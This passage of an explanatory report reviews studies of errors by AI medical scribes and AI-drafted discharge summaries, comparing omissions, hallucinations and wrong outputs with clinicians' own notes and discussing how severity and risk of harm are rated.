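| Anderson and colleagues | December 2024 to February 2025 | List of expected items | 20.3% of items | 2.7% of items | 7.6 |
| Arko and colleagues | 2025 or earlier | Note against transcript | 71% of errors | 25.9% of errors | 2.7 |
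| Asgari and colleagues | 2025 or earlier | Every sentence, in both directions | 1,712 sentences | 191 sentences | 9.0 |
| Fox and colleagues | June and August 2026 | Twelve AI searches and a strict AI review | 143 | 388 | 0.4 |

Two audits found more commission errors than omissions. The first relied on physicians' memories. The second used AI searches aimed mostly at unsupported text, then applied a rule that rejected nearly all suspected omissions. In the remaining audits, reviewers had a transcript, a list or a script they had just read aloud, and found between 2.5 and 9 omissions for each commission error.

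The sentence-by-sentence audit is the strongest single piece of evidence that omissions outnumber unsupported content, because its doctors searched equally thoroughly for both. It also comes from a vendor, but a vendor would gain little from finding more of either. The table doesn't establish the ratio for any given scribe, since Biro's two products differed threefold under the same reviewers.

### Ontario's procurement tests

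The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes before buying them. The agency sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations judged the resulting notes. All 20 approved products showed at least one type of inaccuracy.

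Besides fabricated blood tests and referrals, the notes included a statement that there were "no masses found" and another that the patient had anxiety, neither of which came up in the recordings.

In the audit, 17 of 20 products missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. By that count, omission was the most widespread fault, ahead of wrong drugs (12 products) and inventions (9). The audit's summary chart uses a stricter count, showing only the six products that missed mental-health details in both tests, which makes omission look like the least common fault. The result adds to the thin evidence on mental-health content, but two recordings can't show whether scribes omit it more often than other content.

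The test conditions favored the vendors, who ran the recordings through their software on their own premises and submitted the notes afterwards with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The auditor points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times, so the faults may be those that remained in the attempt it chose to submit.

Accuracy had little effect on which vendors were approved, because it was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy, and a product could score zero on accuracy and still qualify.

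Will Falk, a Toronto consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, objected that the tests covered "2024-era scribes", that better systems have appeared since, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He also said that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate. Most of the audits above also tested older systems. This weakens any claim about today's error rate, but it doesn't justify giving accuracy so little weight in the procurement.

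### Notes that clinicians wrote themselves

An error rate for AI scribes is hard to interpret without one for clinicians, whose own notes are often incomplete or inaccurate. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent eight actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians. The actors posed as ordinary patients and played four scripted cases. The researchers compared 105 notes with the recordings and found 636 errors, about six per note, with at least one error in 90% of the notes.

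Of those errors, 455 were findings that the physicians left out and 181 were findings they charted for events that didn't take place. The physicians thus made 2.5 omissions for every commission error, the same ratio as Biro's product B, so the tendency to omit more than invent is not unique to software.

The six errors per note can't be compared with Biro's 2.9 or Anderson's 16.4 to show which author is better, because each team set its own rules for what belonged in the note. Some of the 181 charted findings may also have been real, because a doctor can look at a patient's posture or skin without saying anything that a sound recording would capture.

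Physicians have a reason to over-document that a scribe lacks, because US insurers pay more for visits with more extensive documentation. The physician's note justified a higher billing level than the recording did in 21 cases and a lower one in 4. The notes supported 40 bills at level 4, one of the higher-paid categories, while the recordings supported 23. Still, not every charted finding that never happened comes from an attempt to earn more.

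UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* describes a study that found similar problems when observers followed nine emergency physicians at two institutions. The observers weren't physicians and may have missed some of what happened, so the true share of inaccurate content could be lower.

For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 primary-care visits by real patients to 11 clinicians of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who had agreed to be filmed, and compared the transcripts with the notes. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the researchers could not find in the transcript. No human or AI scribe had helped with these notes. The researchers suspect that the unsupported content came from templates, which insert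 ready-made text about a normal examination whether or not the clinician has done one.

The notes were more likely to omit issues raised by the patient than issues raised by the clinician. Only 31% covered all the medical issues that the patient had raised, while 49% covered all those that the clinician had raised. For psychosocial issues, such as trouble at home or a shortage of food, the figures were 45% and 92%. Four of the 49 notes had no assessment and plan at all. Clinicians therefore make some of the same errors as a scribe that leaves out a working diagnosis or a remark about low mood, and a clinic that compares the scribe with a perfect note is using a standard that its own notes did not meet.

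### Direct comparisons

A fairer test has a clinician and an AI scribe each write a note on the same visit, and has the same people judge both notes. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, did this for Suki, which sells an ambient scribe, using 97 real visits from October 2024 in five specialties. Suki's software drafted one note for each visit, and a physician from the relevant specialty wrote another from the recording and transcript. Two clinicians scored both notes without knowing which was which.

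The evaluators reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. On the form, they marked only whether any inaccuracy came from hallucinated content, so each evaluator had to decide whether a misheard dose, for example, qualified. Fox and colleagues remark that when a standard flags a fifth of physician-written notes, the results reflect the standard as much as the product. But the same evaluators applied it to both sets, so the gap of 11 percentage points is more useful to a buyer than either figure alone.

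The evaluators also scored the notes from 1 to 5 on a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). In the 2017 study, two raters of emergency notes barely agreed when using this scale. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.22 against 3.80) and lower for succinctness (3.72 against 4.40) and accuracy (3.98 against 4.13). The physicians' notes left out more than the AI notes here, although omissions may be the scribe's most common error. Overall, 47% of the judgements favoured the AI note and 39% the physician's.

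The study's design limits what it can show about ordinary practice. The physicians who wrote the notes had not met the patients, so they could record only what the scribe could also hear. But they could replay the recording, which a doctor in a clinic can't do. One physician wrote all the notes for each specialty, and the results varied widely from writer to writer. In obstetrics, the two evaluators preferred the physician's note 88% and 65% of the time, whereas in cardiology they preferred the AI note 70% and 50% of the time. Suki also excluded recordings that could identify the patient or had very poor sound. Of the 930 visits the team screened, 126 qualified.

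*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports scores for 18 pairs of outpatient notes from a hospital trial, comparing the scribe's notes with those clinicians had written for their own patients. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. As in the Suki study, the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), but 18 pairs are too few to be conclusive.

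In the largest comparison, however, clinicians' notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes for all five visits tested. Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the health service for US veterans, published it in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave recordings of five standardised primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters who didn't know the author of each note scored it on a ten-part version of PDQI-9 with a maximum of 50 points.

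The gap varied by case. According to Federal Practitioner, a journal for clinicians in US government service, the clinicians averaged 43.8 points and the scribes 20.3 for acute low back pain. That gap was especially large, so citing it alone would exaggerate the general difference.

The scribes also scored lower for thoroughness, where they had beaten clinicians in the other two comparisons. The recordings may explain part of this. Two of the five cases featured non-native English accents, one had background noise and one had a speaker in a medical mask, and the gaps were wider in the cases with noise and the mask. Suki's study had excluded the worst recordings. The choice of products also matters, because the VHA result averages 11 tools, and a weak one lowers it, while the other two studies each tested one product already in use. The VHA's contracts with the vendors barred Reddy and colleagues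 from interpreting results by product, so a buyer can't tell whether the best scribes matched the clinicians.

These scores are not error rates, because a rater who gives a note 3 out of 5 for accuracy has not counted its mistakes. A long, well-organised note can score well even if it contains a wrong dose. The scribes also scored lower on freedom from hallucination, one of the ten VHA qualities, but we can't tell from that score how many notes contained invented content.

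The comparisons are also between unedited AI drafts and notes that clinicians considered finished, as Anderson told Federal Practitioner about the VHA study. That study doesn't cover the common case in which a clinician corrects the draft before signing it.

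## Error rates in discharge summaries and other summaries of the chart

Researchers can check a discharge summary years later against the notes its author had, because those notes stay in the patient's record. They can also judge summaries written by doctors and by AI models against the same notes. Auditing an AI scribe, by contrast, requires the recording of the visit, which the clinic may have deleted.

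### What counts as support in a chart

A true statement can lack support in a chart, just as it can in a recording. If the patient's daughter phones on the last morning to say she will manage the tablets, and the doctor mentions this only in the summary, a reviewer will find no support for it in the notes. *VeriFact-BHC*, a dataset for testing whether software can check clinical text, has a separate label for such statements. Its 13,070 statements come from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by people and some by a language model. Each statement is labelled as supported by the patient's record, not supported (which includes contradicted) or not addressed. Under the definitions used here, the statements that the record doesn't address are additions, and most of the unsupported ones are wrong outputs.

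A chart can also support two incompatible statements, as when the team suspects a blood clot and later rules it out. Trusting the latest entry usually works, but copied text can make an old mistake look recent.

Clinicians also write to one another in abbreviations, which a model has to expand to make a summary readable. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026), by Yusuf Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, describes a randomised trial in which a model running on a children's emergency department's own computers drafted 58 discharge documents. The drafts contained 22 unsupported additions and 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

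Finally, a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When researchers at UCSF began the study described next, their version of GPT-4 could take 32,000 tokens, so they excluded any hospital stay whose notes exceeded 31,000. Later models accept much more, but a tool built on one may still read only some of the notes.

### One hundred hospital stays at UCSF

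*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 randomly selected stays of three to six days between 2019 and 2022. For each stay, the researchers took the narrative part of the doctor's original summary and had GPT-4 Turbo write the same part from the earlier notes of the stay.

Twenty-two physicians reviewed the narratives without knowing which ones the model had written. All rated quality, but only the 14 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in inpatient care, looked for errors. Two hospitalists independently checked both narratives for each stay against the full set of notes. Another researcher merged duplicate errors, so the totals include errors that only one of the two noticed.

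| Errors per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies (wrong outputs) | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations (additions) | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model made 60% more errors than the physicians, and omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. It also got more facts wrong. The small difference in hallucinations could be due to chance, and some of the physicians' apparent inventions may have been true, since the researchers suggest that the physicians may have included information that wasn't in the earlier notes.

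The reviewers rated the model's and the physicians' narratives about equally for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5) and had no clear preference between them. They found the model's narratives more concise but less comprehensive, which fits the omissions. A hospital that relied on the overall scores would have missed the model's extra errors, although the average error had about the same potential for harm whether the model or a physician made it.

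The researchers think a prompt with more emphasis on completeness might have reduced the omissions. They also acknowledge that reviewers may have recognised the physicians' narratives by their abbreviations and by the gaps where software had removed identifying details. One of the researchers worked for Ambience Healthcare, which sells an AI scribe. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models, but the physicians' 1.82 errors per narrative are still a useful benchmark.

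### One hundred emergency visits

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on 100 adult visits to UCSF's emergency department between 2012 and 2023. For each visit, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each summarised a single note by the emergency clinician, a simpler task than summarising a hospital stay. Two emergency physicians reviewed the summaries.

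Hallucinations appeared in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors. The three percentages add up to 99%, but only 67% of summaries had an error, so many had more than one kind.

The hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, and the omissions in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. The model may have invented typical follow-up advice because discharge summaries normally contain it and an emergency note may contain very little. Errors in the plan matter because the patient and the next doctor use it to decide what to do. A missing examination finding is easier to recover because it is still in the emergency clinician's note, but only a reader who opens that note will see it.

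GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages are also out of date. They are still often useful for showing a reviewer where to look.

### The Stanford deployment

François Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford tested a newer system on patients who were still in hospital. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the ten-week pilot, which began in August 2025 on a 24-bed unit. Each morning, the unit's 11 hospitalists received an email with an AI-drafted discharge summary for each of their patients, which they could use, edit or ignore.

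The system, MedAgentBrief, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in three steps, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The model wrote a draft from the admission history and the latest note, revised it using the notes in date order, then checked the result and added citations. Readers can choose to show the citations in the *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*.

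MedAgentBrief produced 1,274 daily drafts covering 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text in 57% of the final summaries. They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Grolleau and colleagues sorted the omitted content into three groups:

- discharge plans for stable chronic conditions that had changed little
- diagnostic uncertainty, or competing diagnoses, that the draft conveyed incompletely
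- details that the draft mentioned but should have emphasised more

Only the missing plans are clearly omissions under the definitions used here. If a draft doesn't mention a patient's diabetes, even if it didn't change during the stay, the family doctor can't tell whether the hospital meant the usual treatment to continue. A draft that gives one diagnosis firmly when the team was still considering two is closer to a wrong output. Details that lack emphasis are in the draft, so they aren't missing. The omission rate by this standard is therefore probably below 25%.

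The missing content also had several causes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Some events happened after the model had written the overnight draft, some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the clinical notes, and sometimes the model failed to pick out important details. A better model would help only with the last of these. Drafting later in the day could fix the first, and giving the system access to the results could fix the second.

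One draft correctly recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the treatment course was complete and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. The next doctor could easily have concluded that the patient was still being treated for the original infection.

### Summaries built into the record system

Many hospitals use summarisers that come with their electronic record system. One is IP Insights, from Epic, a large supplier of health records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues that evaluated the tool in a seven-hospital health system. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters and used, on average, 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

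Bodanki and colleagues split the summaries into single facts and built an AI detector to check each one. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five and ran it on the remaining 671, which contained 40,452 facts. It flagged 11.79% of these facts as hallucinations, an average of about seven per summary.

Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated, but a detector of this kind would normally also flag a real event with the wrong date or dose, so the rate is best read as an estimate for all commission errors. The detector was also tested against physicians on only 295 facts. It agreed with them on 96.95%, or all but about nine. If 12% of facts really were unsupported, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with the physicians 88% of the time. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, and the same share held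 across the other summaries, the true rate would be nearer 9%.

The 5.8% figure is harder to interpret. Because so much of a chart is copied text, a tool could skip many notes without losing much, but it could also skip the only note that mentions a fall. Finding out would require counting the relevant facts that the summaries left out, because the share of notes read doesn't measure omissions.

Which notes the model reads may matter more than how many. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* compared one-line summaries by a model and by physicians, using reviewers who didn't know who wrote each one. The model's summaries scored higher when it had selected relevant documents, such as imaging reports and heart scans, than when those documents were available but not selected. The model did as well on charts with many notes as on those with few. The reviewers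 also rated its summaries above the physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The Epic tool was also inconsistent. Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries and found that only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A doctor who has checked one version therefore can't assume that a regenerated one will contain the same facts or mistakes.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 written comments from ten physicians who used another chart summariser inside the record system. Most comments were positive, but when the physicians found a summary inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as "severe" when the notes had it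 as "moderate". The difference could affect whether a doctor considers replacing the valve. The study classes this as a hallucination, but it is a wrong output, since the disease was in the chart.

### Newer comparisons with doctors

In the UCSF hospital study, the doctors made fewer errors than the model. Two studies published in autumn 2026 favour the models.

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini with 649 by clinicians at five London sites. Despite the word "trial" in the title, the study was a review of past admissions. Physicians checked each summary against the full record and were 22.2 percentage points more likely to say they would sign an AI summary with minor edits or none than a clinician's. The AI summaries also scored better for accuracy and completeness and lower for potential harm.

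GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a newer model can't fully explain the better result. The prompt, which clinicians helped design, may have contributed. The clinicians' summaries may also have been weaker than those at UCSF. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which doctors' discharge reports were often incomplete or late. This suggests that an AI summary can be better than the doctor's and still leave out a good deal.

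*Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that researchers at Stony Brook University in New York used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, to summarise 60 cases involving longer hospital stays, which the UCSF study had excluded. Physician reviewers preferred the AI summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them than in the doctors' summaries. One of the researchers, Rachel Wong, described the AI summaries as simpler and more concise. Concise summaries therefore don't always omit more relevant content, although they did at UCSF.

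Doctors may also need the most help with long stays. Wong says that going through weeks or months of reports can take hours, which a doctor at the end of a shift may not have. The Stony Brook result therefore can't show whether GPT-5.2 omits less than GPT-4 Turbo did, doctors omit more when the chart is long, or both.

### Why inventions look rarer at Stanford

The table lists the studies that counted errors by type. The figures for the emergency and Stanford studies are shares of summaries, while those for the hospital study are average numbers of errors per summary.

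| Setting | Model | Who looked for errors | Additions | Wrong outputs | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF hospital stays | GPT-4 Turbo | Hospitalists who didn't know the author | 0.23 each | 0.93 each | 1.75 each |
| UCSF emergency visits | GPT-4 | Emergency physicians | 42% | 10% | 47% |
| Stanford hospital unit | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The physicians using the drafts | 2% | 20% | 25% |

Hallucinations were 21 times as common in the UCSF emergency summaries as in the Stanford drafts, but inaccuracies were half as common. Reviewers may differ in which errors they count as hallucinations and which as inaccuracies. The Stanford team's usage has also varied. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which introduced the Stanford system, used "hallucinations" for all commission errors, including text that contradicts the source.

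Combining the two categories avoids this problem. A commission error of either kind appeared in 42% to 52% of the emergency summaries, compared with 20% to 22% of the Stanford drafts. The ranges allow for summaries that had both kinds. The Stanford rate is still lower, but by a factor of about two.

A newer model probably explains some of the remaining gap. Only the emergency study compared models directly, with the same physicians reviewing two models' summaries of the same visits. GPT-4 produced error-free summaries 33% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than both and likely makes fewer mistakes than GPT-4.

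The two UCSF studies used closely related models but got very different results. GPT-4 Turbo made 23 hallucinations in 100 hospital narratives, so at most 23% contained one, compared with 42% of GPT-4's emergency summaries. The hospital narratives drew on many more notes, which ought to make the task harder. Differences in the prompt, the kind of summary or the reviewers must therefore have had a large effect.

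The design of MedAgentBrief may have helped too, since its last step checks the draft for unsupported statements. The pilot can't show how much, because every draft went through all three steps and none were compared with drafts Gemini wrote in one step. Extra steps don't always reduce errors, since both hallucinations and omissions increased when Asgari and colleagues split a visit transcript into single facts before drafting.

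Who did the rating may matter as much as either. The UCSF hospitalists were doing a research task, with the full notes and instructions to list every error. The Stanford physicians were treating patients and filled in a form about drafts they were using. They would also accept a statement they knew to be true even if it wasn't in the notes, and they may not have checked every detail of events before they took over the patient's care. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to an AI reviewer, the share of notes in which it reported an error rose from 28% to 97%, so a different review standard could easily account for a twofold gap.

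The feedback was also incomplete. The 100 drafts included 88 of the 219 that physicians used in a final summary (40%) and 12 from the 165 discharges where they didn't use the draft (7%). If physicians discarded the worst drafts without comment, the published rates are too low. But physicians who had just found a mistake had more reason to fill in a form, which would make the rates too high.

Voluntary reports also tend to decline as a tool becomes routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European hospital that tested an AI assistant with 28 physicians and then opened it to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it and sent less feedback than the pilot group had. A hospital that kept using the Stanford method after a pilot could therefore see its reported error rate fall while the drafts stayed the same.

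There is also some evidence that invented content remained a problem in systems from the same period. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), which has an Epic employee among its authors, found more invented content in the model's hospital courses than in physicians' own. The Bodanki evaluation suggests the same problem, with about seven flagged facts per summary, although software did the flagging. Neither study used MedAgentBrief, so the Stanford system may invent less than these tools do. Showing that would require a blinded review of its drafts against the full notes, like the one by the UCSF hospitalists.

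## How much harm each kind of error can do

An error rate gives every error the same weight. In the UC Davis survey, one draft left out a patient's use of a supplement, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. The physicians rated the omission 1 and the false diagnosis 4 on a severity scale that ends at 5.

Severity ratings describe the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it, so nearly all the published figures are judgements about potential harm, not counts of injuries. An error in a draft can injure a patient only if the clinician misses it at sign-off, a later reader relies on it and treats the patient differently, and that treatment does harm. Reviewers who rate severity assume the clinician misses the error and estimate the remaining steps.

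A review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed how the model's errors could harm patients, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies.

### How reviewers rate severity

Asgari and colleagues graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. Taylor used a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant potential for serious and imminent harm. The risk could be to the patient, the physician or the health system, so a false statement that only exposed a doctor to a lawsuit could still get a high score. Reviewers in the UCSF study of hospital stays used a scale from 0 to 7, adapted from a US government agency's scale for harm that has already happened. A 1 meant potential for mild, passing distress or inconvenience, and a 4 meant potential for permanent harm.

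The scales can rate the same error differently. If a note names the wrong one of two equally good antibiotics, the error has changed the patient's management, so it is major under the first scheme, but it might score only 1 or 2 under the others.

The examples that Taylor gives for each rating show how much depends on the physician:

- **2:** a draft named the wrong type of ovarian tumour, and another told the patient to have blood drawn in a week when the doctor wanted it a week before the next appointment
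- **3:** a draft wrongly stated that a patient was on methadone, an opioid, and another left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living
- **4:** a draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another gave the wrong dose of a medicine in the plan
- **5:** a draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, and another wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug

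Another doctor could reasonably rate the methadone error above the aspirin error, since a false record of opioid use can affect pain treatment for years. Each physician rated drafts from their own visits, and no second reviewer checked the ratings. Taylor acknowledges that scores could vary between institutions and departments and need local calibration.

Combining the ratings into one score can also hide the worst errors. Taylor's quality score adds up 1 point for each of the four error classes, minus 0.2 for each step of severity, so a perfect note scores 4. A note with one error of the highest severity scores 3, the same as a note with three errors rated 2, 2 and 1. The median score was 4.0 and only 11 of the 356 notes scored below 3, yet 19 notes had an error rated 4 or 5. If those 356 notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts in the pilot contained such an error before anyone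 edited them.

In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), physicians considered pairs of summaries and imagined that the less complete or less correct one had gone into use. They separately rated how bad the resulting harm could be, from none to severe harm or death, and how likely it was. For example, leaving out a penicillin allergy could lead to a fatal reaction, but only if someone prescribes penicillin without asking the patient or checking another record. If reviewers give a single severity score instead, each has to decide privately how to weigh the possible harm against its likelihood.

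### How an error reaches the patient

A false statement does harm when somebody acts on it. A doctor who believed the invented aspirin allergy in the audit by Fox and colleagues could withhold the drug from someone who needs it, and a patient with a stomach ulcer could follow the invented instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain. The metformin error would leave the patient on the old dose when the doctor had presumably meant to change it.

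An omission does harm when it leads someone not to act. If a note leaves out a CT scan, a colleague who relies on the note won't book the scan or chase the result. One draft in the UC Davis survey, which the physician rated 4, left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Weight loss with fatigue can be an early sign of cancer or a side effect of a new drug. If the patient mentions the weight loss again to a different doctor three months later, a complete note would show that it had lasted for months, and the doctor might order tests at once. Without that record, the doctor may treat it as new and suggest waiting a few weeks.

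A later clinician can also assume that the patient didn't have a symptom because the note doesn't mention it. Readers are more likely to suspect gaps in a short, scrappy note than in a long, orderly one. An AI scribe's fluent writing may therefore make its omissions more dangerous, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Omissions are often easier to fix, however, because the next doctor can ask about allergies or breathlessness again, and many do so routinely. A definite false statement gives the doctor no reason to ask. This is probably the main reason reviewers judge a larger share of commission errors than of omissions to be serious. Asking again doesn't help if the patient can't answer, because of dementia for example, or never knew the fact, as with an incidental finding on a scan.

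### Which kind is more often serious

Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations they found, their term for all commission errors, to be major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. The table compares these results with the ratings from UC Davis (hallucinations and accidental inclusions combined) and those for GPT-4 Turbo's summaries in the UCSF hospital study.

| Study | Threshold | Commission errors that reached it | Omissions that reached it |
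|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Could change diagnosis or management | 84 of 191 (44%) | 286 of 1,712 (17%) |
| UC Davis survey | 4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 5 | 14 of 74 (19%) | 7 of 64 (11%) |
| UC Davis survey | 3 or more on the same scale | 37 of 74 (50%) | 19 of 64 (30%) |
| UCSF hospital stays | 4 or more on a scale of 0 to 7 | 1 of 116 (1%) | 5 of 175 (3%) |

In both studies of visit notes, a commission error was more likely to be serious than an omission. In the UC Davis survey, 9 of 41 hallucinations were rated 4 or 5 for severity, compared with 5 of 33 accidental inclusions, meaning real content recorded wrongly. Together, 19% of these commission errors were rated 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions, but so few errors were rated that high that the gap could be due to chance. The gap at 3 or more is wider and harder to attribute to chance. The AI reviewers in the audit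 by Fox and colleagues also rated suspected omissions as highly important less often than suspected errors in general.

The share of omissions that are serious depends heavily on how many trivial ones the reviewers record. If the doctors working for Asgari and colleagues had ignored about three-quarters of the minor omissions, the remaining omissions would have been major as often as the hallucinations were, but there would still have been 286 major omissions. For a hospital that wants to know where most of the danger lies, the number of serious errors is therefore a better guide than the share. The two studies disagree about which kind of serious error is more common. Asgari and colleagues found 3.4 major omissions for every major commission error, while Taylor reports two serious commission errors for every serious omission.

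The main reason is probably that Asgari's doctors searched the transcripts for omissions, while the UC Davis physicians relied on memory. The UC Davis totals would be equal only if those physicians had overlooked half of the serious omissions. That is possible on a day with 20 patients, but a physician is more likely to forget a remark about supplements than a CT scan, so forgetting probably left more minor omissions uncounted than serious ones.

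The unit of counting also contributes to the gap. Asgari and colleagues counted omitted sentences, several of which may concern one fact, and this inflates the number of omissions. The UC Davis physicians gave one rating per error class per note, which reduces it. If the average major omission in Asgari's study took up 3.4 sentences and each major hallucination took up one, the number of major facts omitted would equal the number invented or distorted. It seems unlikely that every omitted fact took up that many sentences, but counting by sentence could account for a good part of the gap.

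The balance between major omissions and major hallucinations also depends on the scribe. The failed experiment in which Asgari's team split the transcript into single facts produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations and 47 of the 286 major omissions. Excluding that experiment, there were about four major omissions per major hallucination. With the team's best prompt, 25 notes contained two major hallucinations and no major omissions. If that result holds outside the company's mock consultations, hallucinations would be the larger remaining danger. It isn't known whether today's commercial scribes perform closer to the best prompt or to the average.

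### Harm from errors in discharge summaries

The UCSF hospital study is the most useful source on discharge summaries because the same blinded reviewers rated errors by physicians and by the model. The average error scored 1.35 out of 7 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians.

The reviewers also rated the potential harm of each summary as a whole. The model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36, both below the level for mild, passing distress. The model made 1.6 times as many errors as the physicians, which probably explains much of the difference, but its harm score was 2.3 times as high. Errors may compound, for instance when a summary omits both a new drug and the blood test that the drug requires. It's also unclear how much a half-point difference means, since reviewers don't all interpret the steps of such a scale the same way.

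The average scores are a poor guide to the most dangerous errors, because most errors are trivial and pull the averages down. Eleven errors in the study scored 4 or more, six made by the model and five by the physicians. Ten of the eleven were omissions, although omissions made up only 55% of all errors. The other was a fact that the model got wrong. None of the 54 hallucinations, by the model or the physicians, scored that high.

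This is the reverse of the pattern in visit notes, where commission errors were more likely to be serious. Eleven errors is a small sample, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. The doctor who wrote a visit note will often see the patient again and may remember what the note lacks. A family doctor who receives a discharge summary wasn't at the hospital. The summary may be their only notice that a scan found a shadow on the lung or that the patient should stop a blood thinner in six weeks, so an omission can mean that nobody outside the hospital knows to follow up.

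Other studies also found low average harm. In the UCSF study of emergency visits, Kornblith reports that individual errors had low potential for harm on average. In the London comparison, the reviewers gave the AI's summaries lower harm ratings than the clinicians' summaries. A hospital comparing a tool with its doctors can use these averages, but it should also ask how many errors received the highest harm grades and read each of those errors.

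### Combining severity with frequency and detectability

A rare error that every clinician notices needs less attention than a common one that nobody does, even if both could do the same damage. Engineers have a standard method for weighing these factors, failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways in which a process can go wrong, called failure modes, and scores each one for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability (how likely people are to miss it). *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024) uses scales from 1 to 10 for all three and describes how the team combines them into a risk priority number. The usual way is to multiply them:

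risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

A high detectability score means that the error is hard to detect, so a higher product always means a greater risk.

Bednarczyk and colleagues adapted the method to AI-drafted discharge summaries. A panel of eight experts drew up the 14 failure modes and converted each of the three scales to five points. Reviewers then used them to score summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had drafted from real patients' charts in Geneva. By the second round, reviewers agreed well on severity and detectability scores. That is encouraging, because hospitals can compare severity ratings only if their reviewers mean the same thing by them. Agreement doesn't show whether the errors with the highest scores are the ones that go on to hurt patients.

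The results depend on where the team sets the steps of each scale. In one version, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) sets the occurrence scale from below 0.01% (failure is unlikely) to above 5% (failures are inevitable). Its detectability scale runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure goes unnoticed to more than 1 in 5. In the UC Davis survey, omissions, hallucinations and accidental inclusions each appeared in more than 9% of the drafts, so all three would get the same, worst occurrence score. Counting only errors rated 4 or 5 lowers the frequencies to 2.0%, 2.5% and 1.4%, which a scale with finer steps in that range could separate.

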